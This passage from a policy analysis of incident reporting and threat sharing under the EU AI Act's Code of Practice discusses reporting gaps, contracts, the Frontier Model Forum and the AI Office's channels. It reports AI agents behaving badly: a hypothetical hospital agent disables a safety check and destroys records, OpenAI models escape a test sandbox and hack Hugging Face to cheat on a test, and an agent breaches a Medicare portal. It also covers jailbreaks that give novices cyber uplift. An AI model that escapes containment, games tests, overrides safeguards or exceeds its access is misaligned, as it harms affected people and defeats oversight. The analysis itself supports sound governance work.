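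That qualification is fair, because a developer can't describe a product it doesn't know about, but it also means that a developer that makes little effort to learn how its model is used has less to document. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that a frontier model's capabilities depend partly on the tools and other systems connected to it, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A signatory that knows little about its customers' products would therefore have trouble showing that its assumptions about use are sound, even if it has met the literal terms of the documentation duty.

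Measure 9.2 creates a more practical reason to cooperate. While a serious incident remains unresolved, the signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. In the hospital example, much of the information the signatory needs for the root cause analysis is in the software firm's logs. The signatory need only report "to the best of [its] knowledge", but it could explain very little without the agent's instructions or permissions.

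### Reports that other laws require

Several laws could require someone to report the hospital's loss, but none of them requires that person to tell the model's developer.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, users of high-risk systems | Hospital | Software firm first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately, which the draft guidance reads as within 24 hours |
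| AI Act, makers of high-risk systems | Software firm | National authority, which must tell the Commission | Two, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Hospital | National cyber-incident team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later |
| GDPR | Hospital | Data protection authority | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
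| The Code | Model developer | AI Office | Two to 15 days after it learns of its model's involvement |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would be the most useful. According to the European Commission's draft, the hospital would have to take over the software firm's reporting duties if the firm didn't answer within 24 hours. The firm would have to investigate, and would have to inform the authorities before altering the agent in a way that might affect a later inquiry into the causes. In the example, the firm changed the agent's permissions on Monday morning.

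If the firm investigated and couldn't explain why the agent had switched off the check, it would have good reason to ask the developer, and it would have to describe the incident to get a useful answer. The AI Office might hear of the case separately, because national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident reported to them under these rules.

However, these duties don't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* confirms that the duty to report serious incidents starts on the same dates.

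Even then, the hospital's agent would probably fall outside the rules. A system that decides which emergency patients doctors treat first is high-risk, but one that only tidies files generally isn't. The amendment also narrowed the high-risk category slightly, so a system that only assists users or improves performance no longer automatically counts as a safety component if its failure creates no risk to health or safety.

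If the agent were part of a medical device, the AI Act would require its maker to report only breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The maker would report other harm to the medical device authorities under medical device rules. The same limit applies to some high-risk systems in sectors, such as energy and water, that already have equivalent reporting duties.

For now, the hospital would most likely report under NIS2 and the GDPR. Those reports go to cybersecurity and privacy officials, who may have no reason to ask which model the software used.

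### What Anthropic's contracts ask of customers

A developer can fill some of these gaps by contract. Anthropic's terms show how far one signatory has gone.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, covers direct customers, those who use Claude through a cloud provider or authorised reseller, and the end users of products built on it. The policy asks them to "please notify us" if they see inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs, but sets no deadline for reporting and no penalty for not reporting.

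Anthropic is stricter about threats to its own service. Its commercial terms require customers to report security problems "promptly", and the version for customers who buy through a reseller applies this to compromised accounts and attacks. The software firm would have to tell Anthropic if a thief stole the firm's password, but under the policy it would only be invited to report that its agent had destroyed a hospital's records.

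Anthropic's reseller terms and its contract for schools also require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including about how they use the service. Its terms for customers using Claude on Google's cloud had the same clause, and required those customers to make reasonable efforts to hold their own users to Anthropic's rules (Anthropic, 2024). Software firms that bought access through another company therefore still had contractual obligations to Anthropic.

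The clause is a limited source of incident reports. Anthropic's requests must support compliance with the usage policy, so a customer could argue that the clause doesn't cover an honest accident. The clause requires customers to answer questions, but it doesn't give Anthropic a right to inspect the logs on their servers or a hospital's. Anthropic also has to know enough about an incident to ask. Its safeguards team monitors use of its services for breaches of the policy, but 300 mistaken merges might not look like a breach.

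The policy also requires companies whose chatbots or agents talk to the public to disclose that people are dealing with AI, but it doesn't require them to name Anthropic, Claude or the model. This protects the companies' commercial secrets, but someone who has been harmed may not know which developer to contact.

### Why companies keep quiet

The software firm would worry first about liability, because a written account of how its agent deleted patient files would be useful evidence for the hospital's lawyers. In the Code's recitals, signatories recognise that a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but their recognition wouldn't stop a court from reading the software firm's email.

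The firm might also fear how the developer would respond. Anthropic's policy makes companies responsible for ensuring that their agents comply with it, and Anthropic can suspend or end a customer's access if it suspects a violation. A firm that reported its agent for switching off a safeguard might worry that it was admitting to a violation. If its whole product runs on Claude, losing access could cost it far more than the hospital's claim.

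Confidentiality is a more legitimate reason for not reporting an incident. The records belong to the hospital's patients, and the software firm normally handles them only on the hospital's instructions, so it can't simply send the agent's full log to a developer, who may be in another country. The firm also has a reputation to protect, and blaming "a database error" would worry other hospitals less than saying its agent disabled a safety check.

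Finally, the firm may not know whether the problem came from the model, the firm's instructions, the permissions it gave the agent or an error in the database. Some products also switch between several models, so the firm might have to work out which one was running on Friday night.

### Which remedies would help most

Suppose hospitals tell the software firm about 80% of such failures, the firm traces 50% of those to the model, and it reports 20% of the traced cases to the developer. The developer then hears of 8% of the failures. If hospitals reported every failure, the developer would hear of 10%. If hospitals still reported 80% but the firm passed on 60% of the cases it traced, the developer would hear of 24%. With these invented figures, giving software firms a reason to report would help much more than giving hospitals a better reporting form.

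A contractual duty to report is the most direct remedy, because developers already write the terms. It should be narrow, covering for example injuries, data that nobody can restore, and agents that get round a safeguard. A duty to report every wrong answer would produce too many trivial reports. A 72-hour deadline would match the GDPR's, and resellers would have to include the same clause in their own contracts. The main weakness is enforcement, since a developer can't easily penalise a customer for failing to report an incident the developer doesn't know about. Customers might also prefer a rival with no such clause, so signatories have good reason to introduce one together.

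Protection for companies that report would make the duty easier to accept. A developer could promise not to suspend a customer over an incident that the customer reports promptly and honestly, unless the customer had been reckless. This would resemble the Code's ban on retaliation against independent external evaluators, and it would be a very small concession for the developer. But it can't protect the software firm from the hospital's claim for damages. The legal protection that Gailmard and colleagues propose for companies that report wouldn't do so either if it followed the aviation scheme it is based on, because that scheme shields people from official penalties but not from lawsuits.

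**Standard forms** would help companies report incidents without revealing confidential data or waiting until they know the cause. The first report could leave out patient data and contain only the model version, the agent's instructions and permissions, the actions it took, and the number of records affected. The form should accept "unknown" as the cause. The Commission published a draft form for high-risk systems alongside its guidance (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and there is a separate form for systemic-risk models. If the forms used the same fields, a software firm could send the developer most of what it had already prepared for the authorities. The Commission has promised to explain how the overlapping duties fit together.

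Software firms can solve part of the last problem by recording the model and version next to each action in the agent's log. The Code lists model identification as an example of a technique for making AI agents safer. Recording this information takes little effort if set up in advance, but a firm may be unable to reconstruct it afterwards.

Without waiting for any of this, a signatory could call its 20 largest business customers every few months and ask what their agents had done that surprised them. Small customers would get less attention, but they could still report through the ordinary channel.

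These remedies work less well for open-weight models, because the developer may not know that the software firm has downloaded the model. A licence can require reports, but the developer has no account to suspend if the reports don't arrive. The developer can still publish a contact address in the model's documentation. The reports it receives may be unusually good, because a firm that runs its own copy knows exactly which version failed and can keep that version unchanged while both companies try to reproduce the failure.

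## Sharing threat information among developers and with regulators

When a developer bans someone for planning an attack with its model, that person can open an account with a rival the same day, and the rival will see a new customer with no history. Attackers also split their work across several companies' models, so each company may have too little evidence to act on.

A warning can also be about the model rather than the user. A prompt that gets past Claude's safeguards may get past Gemini's too. If one company's agent breaks out of a test environment, agents of similar ability at other companies may be able to do the same.

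### What the Code says about sharing

Under the Code, problems with one company's model can affect how other companies assess their own. The text published by the Future of Life Institute requires signatories to take into account relevant information about "similar models" when they list possible systemic risks. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can also be a reason for them to reassess their own model and Framework.

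A signatory has to hear about another developer's incident or near miss before it can act on it. Serious incidents often reach the press, but near misses rarely do, and the Code doesn't require a company to tell its rivals about either. The Code mentions information-sharing agreements only in its recital on cooperation. That recital is mostly about downstream companies and civil society, although it also mentions the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and the need for developers to collaborate.

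Information from the AI Office has a stronger status because Measure 2.1 requires signatories to consider it, whether the Office sends it to them directly or publishes it. If OpenAI reported an incident, the Office could therefore warn the other signatories, who would have to consider the warning. The AI Act protects the confidentiality of what companies submit, so the Office would have to leave out trade secrets. But a warning that an agent had escaped through a flaw in a widely used program would reveal little about the model.

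### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, runs the main private channel. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. According to the Forum's own announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had already tried this on a small scale, for example by notifying researchers at other member firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's threat reports.

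The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them and how to recognise them.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or a model's ability to act autonomously.

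This list omits harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The Iranian operators who used ChatGPT to write articles under invented names were using it as ordinary customers do, though for a purpose that OpenAI forbids, and weren't trying to break into the model or tamper with it. Members may well warn each other about such campaigns, but the agreement as the Forum describes it doesn't clearly cover them.

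Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including model evaluations, better safeguards and systems that detect misuse. A company could add a jailbreak that a rival shared to its own tests, but presumably couldn't cite it in an advertisement criticizing the rival's safeguards.

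Little public information is available about the results. By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, such as questions about a pathogen that could come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. In May it reported that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

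The Forum has not said how many warnings members sent, how quickly others acted on them, or whether any of them stopped an attack. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public either, which makes it hard to tell how anyone would enforce it. The Forum's statements are decent evidence that members share information, but weak evidence that the sharing works well, because the Forum depends on the companies whose cooperation it describes.

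The best-known use of the channel had an obvious commercial motive. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum to share signs that Chinese companies were copying their models, according to a Bloomberg report retold in *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*. The method, called adversarial distillation, trains a new model on the answers of a better one. The Forum's director told the US House of Representatives that the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). That is a real safety risk, but it would be more reassuring if members also shared warnings this readily when they had only embarrassment to expect from it.

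The Forum's membership also limits sharing. Meta belongs to the Forum but refused to sign the Code, while xAI and Mistral have signed the Code's safety chapter but don't belong to the Forum. DeepSeek and Alibaba have neither joined the Forum nor signed the Code. A user whom OpenAI bans can therefore move to a company that will not get the warning. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers and is exploring how to share it with governments.

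### What cybersecurity's sharing centres do differently

US banks set up an information sharing and analysis centre in 1999, and electricity companies, hospitals and other industries have their own. A bank that receives a fraudulent email can send the centre the address it came from. The centre removes the bank's name and passes the address to its other members, whose software may block it within minutes. Senders can attach a label from the Traffic Light Protocol to show how widely a warning may be shared. "Red" restricts it to the people in the exchange, and "clear" lets anyone publish it.

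AI developers could easily copy the labels and the common format. Anonymity is harder with six members, because a detailed description of a jailbreak may reveal whose model it works on. Jailbreak warnings also take more work to act on. A malicious address is the same for every bank, and each can block it with almost no effort, but a developer that receives a jailbreak has to test it on its own model, perhaps reword it, and then change its filters or retrain the model. If the warning leaks in the meantime, others can use the jailbreak in an attack.

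Meserole told Congress that policymakers should build on the existing centres and channels, because trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for a new "AI threat fusion center". In security policy, fusion centres combine intelligence from different organisations. Meserole, who runs one of the existing channels, is probably right about cyber-attacks, where the existing centres have long experience. His argument is less convincing for covert influence campaigns, which have no obvious equivalent of the banks' centre.

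European signatories also need a channel for sharing threat information that is open to them. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive already provides for voluntary sharing arrangements between companies, which could be used for warnings about AI-enabled attacks. These arrangements would be poorly suited to reporting a model that helps people make poisons.

### Competition law, secrecy and personal data

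EU competition law bars competitors from exchanging information, such as future prices or product plans, that helps them coordinate instead of competing. The Court of Justice has held that even a single meeting can break this rule. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, more than three times the percentage limit on AI Act fines for model developers.

Sharing a jailbreak should raise few competition concerns, since it reveals nothing about prices to rivals. Sharing capabilities of concern is more delicate, because a company that warns others about what its next model can do also reveals what it is about to sell. The company could reduce the risk by describing the danger and the test that revealed it, while leaving out the release date and other product details.

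Agreeing on how to respond is riskier than sharing the facts. If all six Forum members promised to refuse any customer that one of them had banned, this might look like a collective boycott. Each company should read the evidence and decide for itself how to treat the customer.

Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a proposed US bill that would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Meserole asked for clear guidance on antitrust law and export controls. Six large companies have shared information for well over a year under the present rules, so the law evidently doesn't prevent sharing. It probably leads lawyers to limit what engineers can send and slow them down. A US law also wouldn't protect anyone from an EU fine. The European Commission enforces EU competition law and contains the AI Office, so it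 is well placed to explain what developers may share.

The Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties to regulators, which could quite easily happen under the Code. For example, if Google told OpenAI that a criminal group had used ChatGPT in a serious attack on a company's network, OpenAI would then be aware that its model might have been involved, and might have five days to report to the AI Office.

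The Forum would like legislators to design the rules so that sharing information with other developers doesn't trigger a duty to report it to regulators, or vice versa. That is sensible for jailbreaks and near misses, which don't need individual reports. It would be a bad rule for actual harm, because a company could then learn of a serious incident from a rival and withhold it from the regulator.

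Data protection law matters most when a warning identifies a person, especially as someone suspected of planning a crime. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts for suspected weapons research, 100 of them by mistake. If five other companies automatically copied the ban list, 100 innocent people, many of them probably chemists, would lose access to six services instead of one.

Developers can avoid much of this by sharing attackers' methods first and their names only when necessary. OpenAI could give a rival the website of a fake research institute, the pattern of its prompts and the jailbreak it used. The rival could then search its own records and reach its own conclusion. Neither this approach nor sharing a list of old email addresses would catch an attacker who changes everything between services.

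### The AI Office's reporting tools

The AI Office has opened three channels for people outside its staff. It launched the first, a whistleblower tool, at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The other two were in place when enforcement began in August 2026.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a developer, such as employees, contractors and shareholders | Possible breaches of the AI Act by model developers, or involving AI systems that the Office supervises | Yes |
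| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's developer | No |
| Complaint tool | Anyone | Alleged breaches involving AI systems that the Office supervises, but not of Articles 53 to 55 | No |

None of these channels is meant for reporting incidents. The downstream channel takes complaints that a developer has broken the law, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The complaining company must fill in and sign a form, explain why it qualifies and give reasons for its complaint. The software firm whose agent merged 300 patients' files could report that the agent had switched off a safety check, but that alone wouldn't show that the developer broke any rule. The hospital couldn't use the channel because it only uses the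 product.

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to tell others about reporting channels. A signatory that sent its customers to the downstream channel would misdirect most of them, so it would do better to set up its own address for incident reports.

Ordinary users have a similar difficulty. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints that an AI system such as ChatGPT broke the rules for AI systems, but it excludes complaints under Article 55, such as a complaint that OpenAI failed to assess the systemic risks of the model behind ChatGPT.

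The whistleblower tool is the most promising of the three for monitoring, because employees may know about an incident that their company hasn't reported. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving a name, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Early users took a considerable risk, however. Even an anonymous report can reveal who wrote it if only a few people knew about the incident, and Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that legal protection against retaliation would apply only from August 2026, some eight months after the launch.

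### Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Office can also receive warnings from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then request information or evaluate the model.

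The Commission had wanted the scientific panel's alerts to cover the year before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission expected the Office to act on them from August 2025. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so the panel couldn't send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

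The panel's members know a lot about frontier models, and some work for organisations that test them. Marius Hobbhahn, for instance, co-founded Apollo Research, which has people inside OpenAI. This could help the panel spot a danger early, but a member who learned of one under a confidentiality agreement might not be free to tell the others. Testing contracts could remove this obstacle by expressly allowing evaluators to warn the AI Office.

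### Hugging Face: who knew what, and when

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face. They got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test they were taking, as Stan (2026) recounts in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The public record gives this sequence:

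| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Week of 20 July | The intrusion becomes public, and OpenAI confirms that its models were responsible |
| 31 July | Senior Commission officials say developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks; by now Anthropic's models have been involved in hacking incidents too |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| By 13 August | Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to steer the AI Act through it, complains about how the EU found out |
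| By 8 September | OpenAI has filed a serious incident report, presumably about this intrusion |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents |
| November | The Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model broke containment |

The entry for 31 July comes from Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from "a company blog post", according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

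Herbosch, by contrast, writes that the AI Office heard directly from OpenAI. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI contacted the Office around the time it published the post, or afterwards. The order matters because a regulator told before publication can warn other developers before attackers read the details. Outsiders cannot tell which came first without the date of OpenAI's first message to the Office.

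*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that the Act may also not have required OpenAI to report. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, and a break-in may not cause enough harm to qualify. The Code is clearer for signatories, because its five-day deadline applies to a "serious cybersecurity breach" and it covers a model's whole lifecycle, including testing. OpenAI had signed the Code, so reporting was the safer choice.

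The details useful to other developers were how the models had escaped and which software had the flaw. A company that ran its tests with the same software could have had the same problem that week, and any signatory with similar agents had good reason to search its own records for escapes. The scientific panel's main contribution came later, when it supplied questions for the Commission's November requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Those questions help the Office understand what went wrong, but they came too late to serve as a warning.

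### The Australian Medicare portal

In the second case, the government concerned took much longer to find out. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government learned of it only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

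At least two months passed between the breach and the notice. If OpenAI knew in June, it left the portal's operators unable to check for damage during that time. If it found out only in September, its monitoring had missed an agent inside a government system all summer. A failure to share information needs a different remedy from a failure to detect a breach.

The Code's deadlines would help only with the first, since they run from the day the company becomes aware. Even then, the developer has to tell only the authorities, not the organisation whose system its agent entered. If the same thing happened to a French hospital, OpenAI could meet its deadline and the hospital might still not know about it until an official called. A developer should therefore contact the victim at the same time as the regulator, and the AI Office could ask in every case whether it has done so.

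### Cryptography and early notice to one government

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that, while testing unreleased models, each company independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects internet traffic. The companies informed the US government before the public, and have not named the algorithms or released their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public.

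Secrecy was reasonable here, because a full description would have helped attackers long before everyone could replace the algorithms. While the details were secret, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks on 2 December to speed up their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. The US briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

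It is unclear whether the AI Office heard before the public did. European banks and ministries rely on much the same cryptography as American ones, so a few days' notice would have been useful to them too. But the Code doesn't require such notice. Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents apply once something has gone wrong, and here nobody had used the weaknesses in an attack. The Model Report would cover a model's dangerous capabilities, but it normally isn't due until release, and a company could test a model for months before that.

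There are good arguments for telling few people about such a discovery, and each extra government told makes a leak more likely. Security laws in a company's own country may also restrict what it can tell foreign officials. Still, a signatory could agree with the AI Office in advance on a secure contact and on what a first warning would contain. A warning such as "Start replacing these systems now" would have been enough for a European bank to act on while telling an attacker very little.

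## How monitoring findings change decisions about a model

A signatory that finds or receives a warning must decide whether to change anything about its model. A forum post might justify only a few hours of testing, but the signatory can be required to take the model off the market if a danger is confirmed.

### From a finding to a decision

Under the Code's text as published by the Future of Life Institute, a finding can lead to four steps:

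1. **Continuous assessment (Measure 1.2).** Throughout a model's life, the signatory draws on post-market monitoring, information about serious incidents, and "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, which it runs at trigger points set in advance. If these suggest a problem, it investigates more broadly or deeply, or starts a full assessment.
2. **A fresh judgement (Measure 4.1).** In a full assessment, the signatory compares each risk with its criteria for what is acceptable. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, it needs measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.
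3. **Action (Measure 4.2).** If a risk is no longer acceptable, or foreseeably soon won't be, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risk again. A restriction can be as simple as a change to the licence.
4. **An updated Model Report (Measure 7.6).** The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk has been "materially undermined". The AI Office gets the new version within five business days of its approval inside the company.

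In practice, the test in the fourth step comes first, because the grounds that require an updated report also require a full assessment. These grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, a material change in how people use the model, and new evidence that the earlier tests were wrong.

When a finding calls for an update to a model's report, the Code requires signatories to make it within "a reasonable amount of time" but sets no fixed deadline. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with a few exceptions, even if monitoring has found nothing.

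### Three hints that a model helps novices attack

Suppose a company's Model Report rates the cyber risk of its chatbot's model as acceptable because novices can't carry out a serious attack with its help, and because filters block most people who try. The company has put the model in tier 1, using the tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. A tier 1 model offers help comparable to public sources, or assists with known methods of attack. A tier 2 model substantially helps small organisations, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

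Then it receives three findings:

- **Logs.** Investigators find 40 accounts whose users ask beginners' questions and end up with working attack scripts.
- **A forum post.** Someone shares a prompt and boasts that it got him into a company's network although he can't program.
- **An evaluator's report.** Thirty novices tried to break into a practice network. Nine of the 15 who used the model succeeded, compared with three of the 15 who didn't.

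Each finding could have an innocent explanation. The 40 users may be students on a security course, and the forum user may be lying. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 3% of the time. A practice network may also be easier to break into than a real one.

To combine the findings, the company could start with a rough estimate of a 10% chance that the model belongs in tier 2, or odds of 1 to 9. It might then judge that the log finding is three times as likely if the model is in tier 2 as if it isn't, the forum post twice as likely, and the evaluator's result five times as likely. If the three findings are independent, the company can multiply these figures to get 30. The odds become 30 to 9, a probability of about 77%.

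But suppose 34 of the 40 accounts used the prompt from the forum, and the evaluator gave its novices the same prompt. The three findings are then largely one finding. If the two weaker ones add nothing to the evaluator's result, the odds rise only to 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. The correct probability is likely somewhat higher, because the other six accounts used different wording and began before the post appeared.

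The inputs are guesses, so 36% and 77% are only illustrative. The calculation is useful because it makes staff ask whether the second finding would exist without the first. They can check this by comparing dates, recounting the accounts without the shared prompt, and asking the evaluator where its method came from.

Overlapping findings can still be useful for different questions. The surge of accounts after the forum post adds little to what is known about the model's abilities, but it is the best evidence of how many people are trying the method.

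| Question | Best evidence in the example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help a novice complete an attack? | The evaluator's trial | Few participants and a practice target |
| Do the safeguards stop such requests? | Running the forum prompt on the released model | Other prompts may work better |
| How many people are trying? | Logs | Attackers may use different wording or other companies' models |
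| Has anyone been harmed? | Only the forum user's boast | Needs reports from victims, customers or investigators |

### When the case for acceptable risk is "materially undermined"

The forum post alone would probably not meet this test. Staff can try the prompt and usually block it if it works. A single jailbreak that is quickly fixed doesn't invalidate the case for acceptable risk, unless the Model Report claimed that the filters were perfect.

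The evaluator's result is more serious because it contradicts one of the two reasons the company gave for accepting the risk. At 36%, the model is still more likely to be in tier 1 than in tier 2. But the company needs only reasonable grounds to think its earlier reasoning no longer holds before it reassesses, even if it isn't convinced that the risk is unacceptable. That reasoning had to include a safety margin, and the rise from 10% to 36% probably uses up that margin. The company should therefore start a full assessment now, without waiting for proof of a real attack.

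OpenAI has been similarly cautious, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

The Code doesn't specify what the company must do with the model during the full assessment. A sensible response would be to block the prompt at once and limit the riskiest cyber functions to vetted customers. OpenAI already runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it describes as a way to reduce misuse while helping legitimate defenders. The Code requires a signatory to finish its Model Report update before releasing a deliberate change that triggers the update. This shouldn't delay an emergency filter, because the finding, not the filter, triggered the update.

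The company could then repeat the trial with more novices, a harder target and prompts that don't come from the forum. If the results put the model in tier 2, the company would need to add the safeguards planned for that tier before it could lift the restrictions. It would have to withdraw the model only if no safeguards could make the risk acceptable.

The decision would have been easier if the Model Report had listed more specific conditions that would defeat its reasoning. The occurrence of any listed condition is a ground for an update. If the company had listed "at least half of novices can complete our standard practice intrusion with the model's help", the evaluator's result would have immediately settled whether the condition was met. People would have argued over a vaguer condition, such as "a significant increase in cyber capabilities".

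### Near misses and the incident template

If an attacker later used the same prompt to cause a serious breach at a hospital, the company would have to report it. The Commission published a template for such reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine required items of information, which match those in Measure 9.2.

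Under the ninth item, which covers related patterns and near misses, the company would describe the 40 accounts, the forum post and any similar attacks that a firewall had stopped.

The first report has to cover only items one to seven. The root cause and the patterns can follow in later reports, so the AI Office may not learn at first that there were warning signs. Those signs could be the most useful part for other developers, who could look for them in their own records. Companies may report the signs earlier, and should if they can.

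The ninth item can also embarrass a company by showing what it knew before the harm occurred. A company that hardly monitors its model will have little to enter, so the AI Office should not take an empty field as evidence that there were no warning signs.

According to act legal, the template also has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although a company may have to file several reports over many months.

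### What signatories publish about their monitoring

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe their monitoring in different kinds of documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of its Framework under the Code. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a general policy on severe risks from its models. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, but it lists its monitoring channels on its Transparency Hub. That page, which Anthropic updated in July 2026, covers its voluntary commitments. In a transparency report for the EU, Anthropic says it uses classifiers to look for specific breaches of its usage rules.

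The table compares these documents with the Code's eleven example methods. "Not mentioned" means the company doesn't name the method in these documents, though it may still use it.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback, reporting channels and incident forms (three methods) | Named | Not mentioned | Named |
| Bug bounties | Not mentioned | Named | Named |
| Community evaluations and leaderboards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
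| Dialogue with affected stakeholders | Partly: may ask "other stakeholders" for input | Not mentioned | Partly: works with civil society on child safety and elections |
| Repositories, malware, forums and social media | Partly: reviews activity outside its platform | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Joint research with outside scientists | Partly: uses academics' feedback | Partly: uses outside research and evaluations | Named |
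| Logs and metadata | Partly: classifiers and automated detection | Partly: "monitoring and analysis" | Partly: classifiers |
| Breaches of use restrictions | Partly: investigations | Partly: account moderation | Named |
| Hidden chains of thought | Not mentioned as a method | Partly: possible safeguard for high-risk internal use | Not mentioned |
| **Who reviews findings** | Response teams investigate incidents; a Safety Advisory Group advises on risk; the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees it for the EU | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Board, Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside reviewers see regular Risk Reports |
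| **What triggers action** | Grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk is materially undermined; a check every six months | New capabilities that could undermine that case; monitoring "may" lead to updates | Capability and usage thresholds; tests at set intervals; Risk Reports every three to six months |

"Not mentioned" can be misleading, because a company may use a source that its documents omit, as earlier cases show. OpenAI ran a jailbreak bounty for GPT-5, but its summary doesn't mention bounties. Google's analysts found PROMPTFLUX in a malware collection, but Google's Framework doesn't mention such collections.

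Another example is OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), an account of how its practices fit the EU's rules, published on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It covers testing before release, outside experts, and watermarks. The Code mentions watermarks under its ninth method, and OpenAI is extending them from images to audio. The article has almost nothing on monitoring after release, although the company's Framework summary lists automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, and notices from regulators and the press. Someone who read only the article might therefore conclude that OpenAI hardly monitors its models.

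xAI (2026) also uses the Code's terms in its latest Framework. It sorts a model's behaviour into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. In the earlier example, the forum prompt would be evidence of abuse potential and the evaluator's trial would be evidence of a dual-use capability. The distinction is useful because a new filter might fix the first but would leave the second unchanged.

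OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's in a few places. The Code lets a signatory skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed". OpenAI will skip it if capabilities have not "materially" changed, and doesn't mention propensities or affordances. OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run lighter-touch evaluations, which the Code requires. The full version that goes to the AI Office may be stricter.

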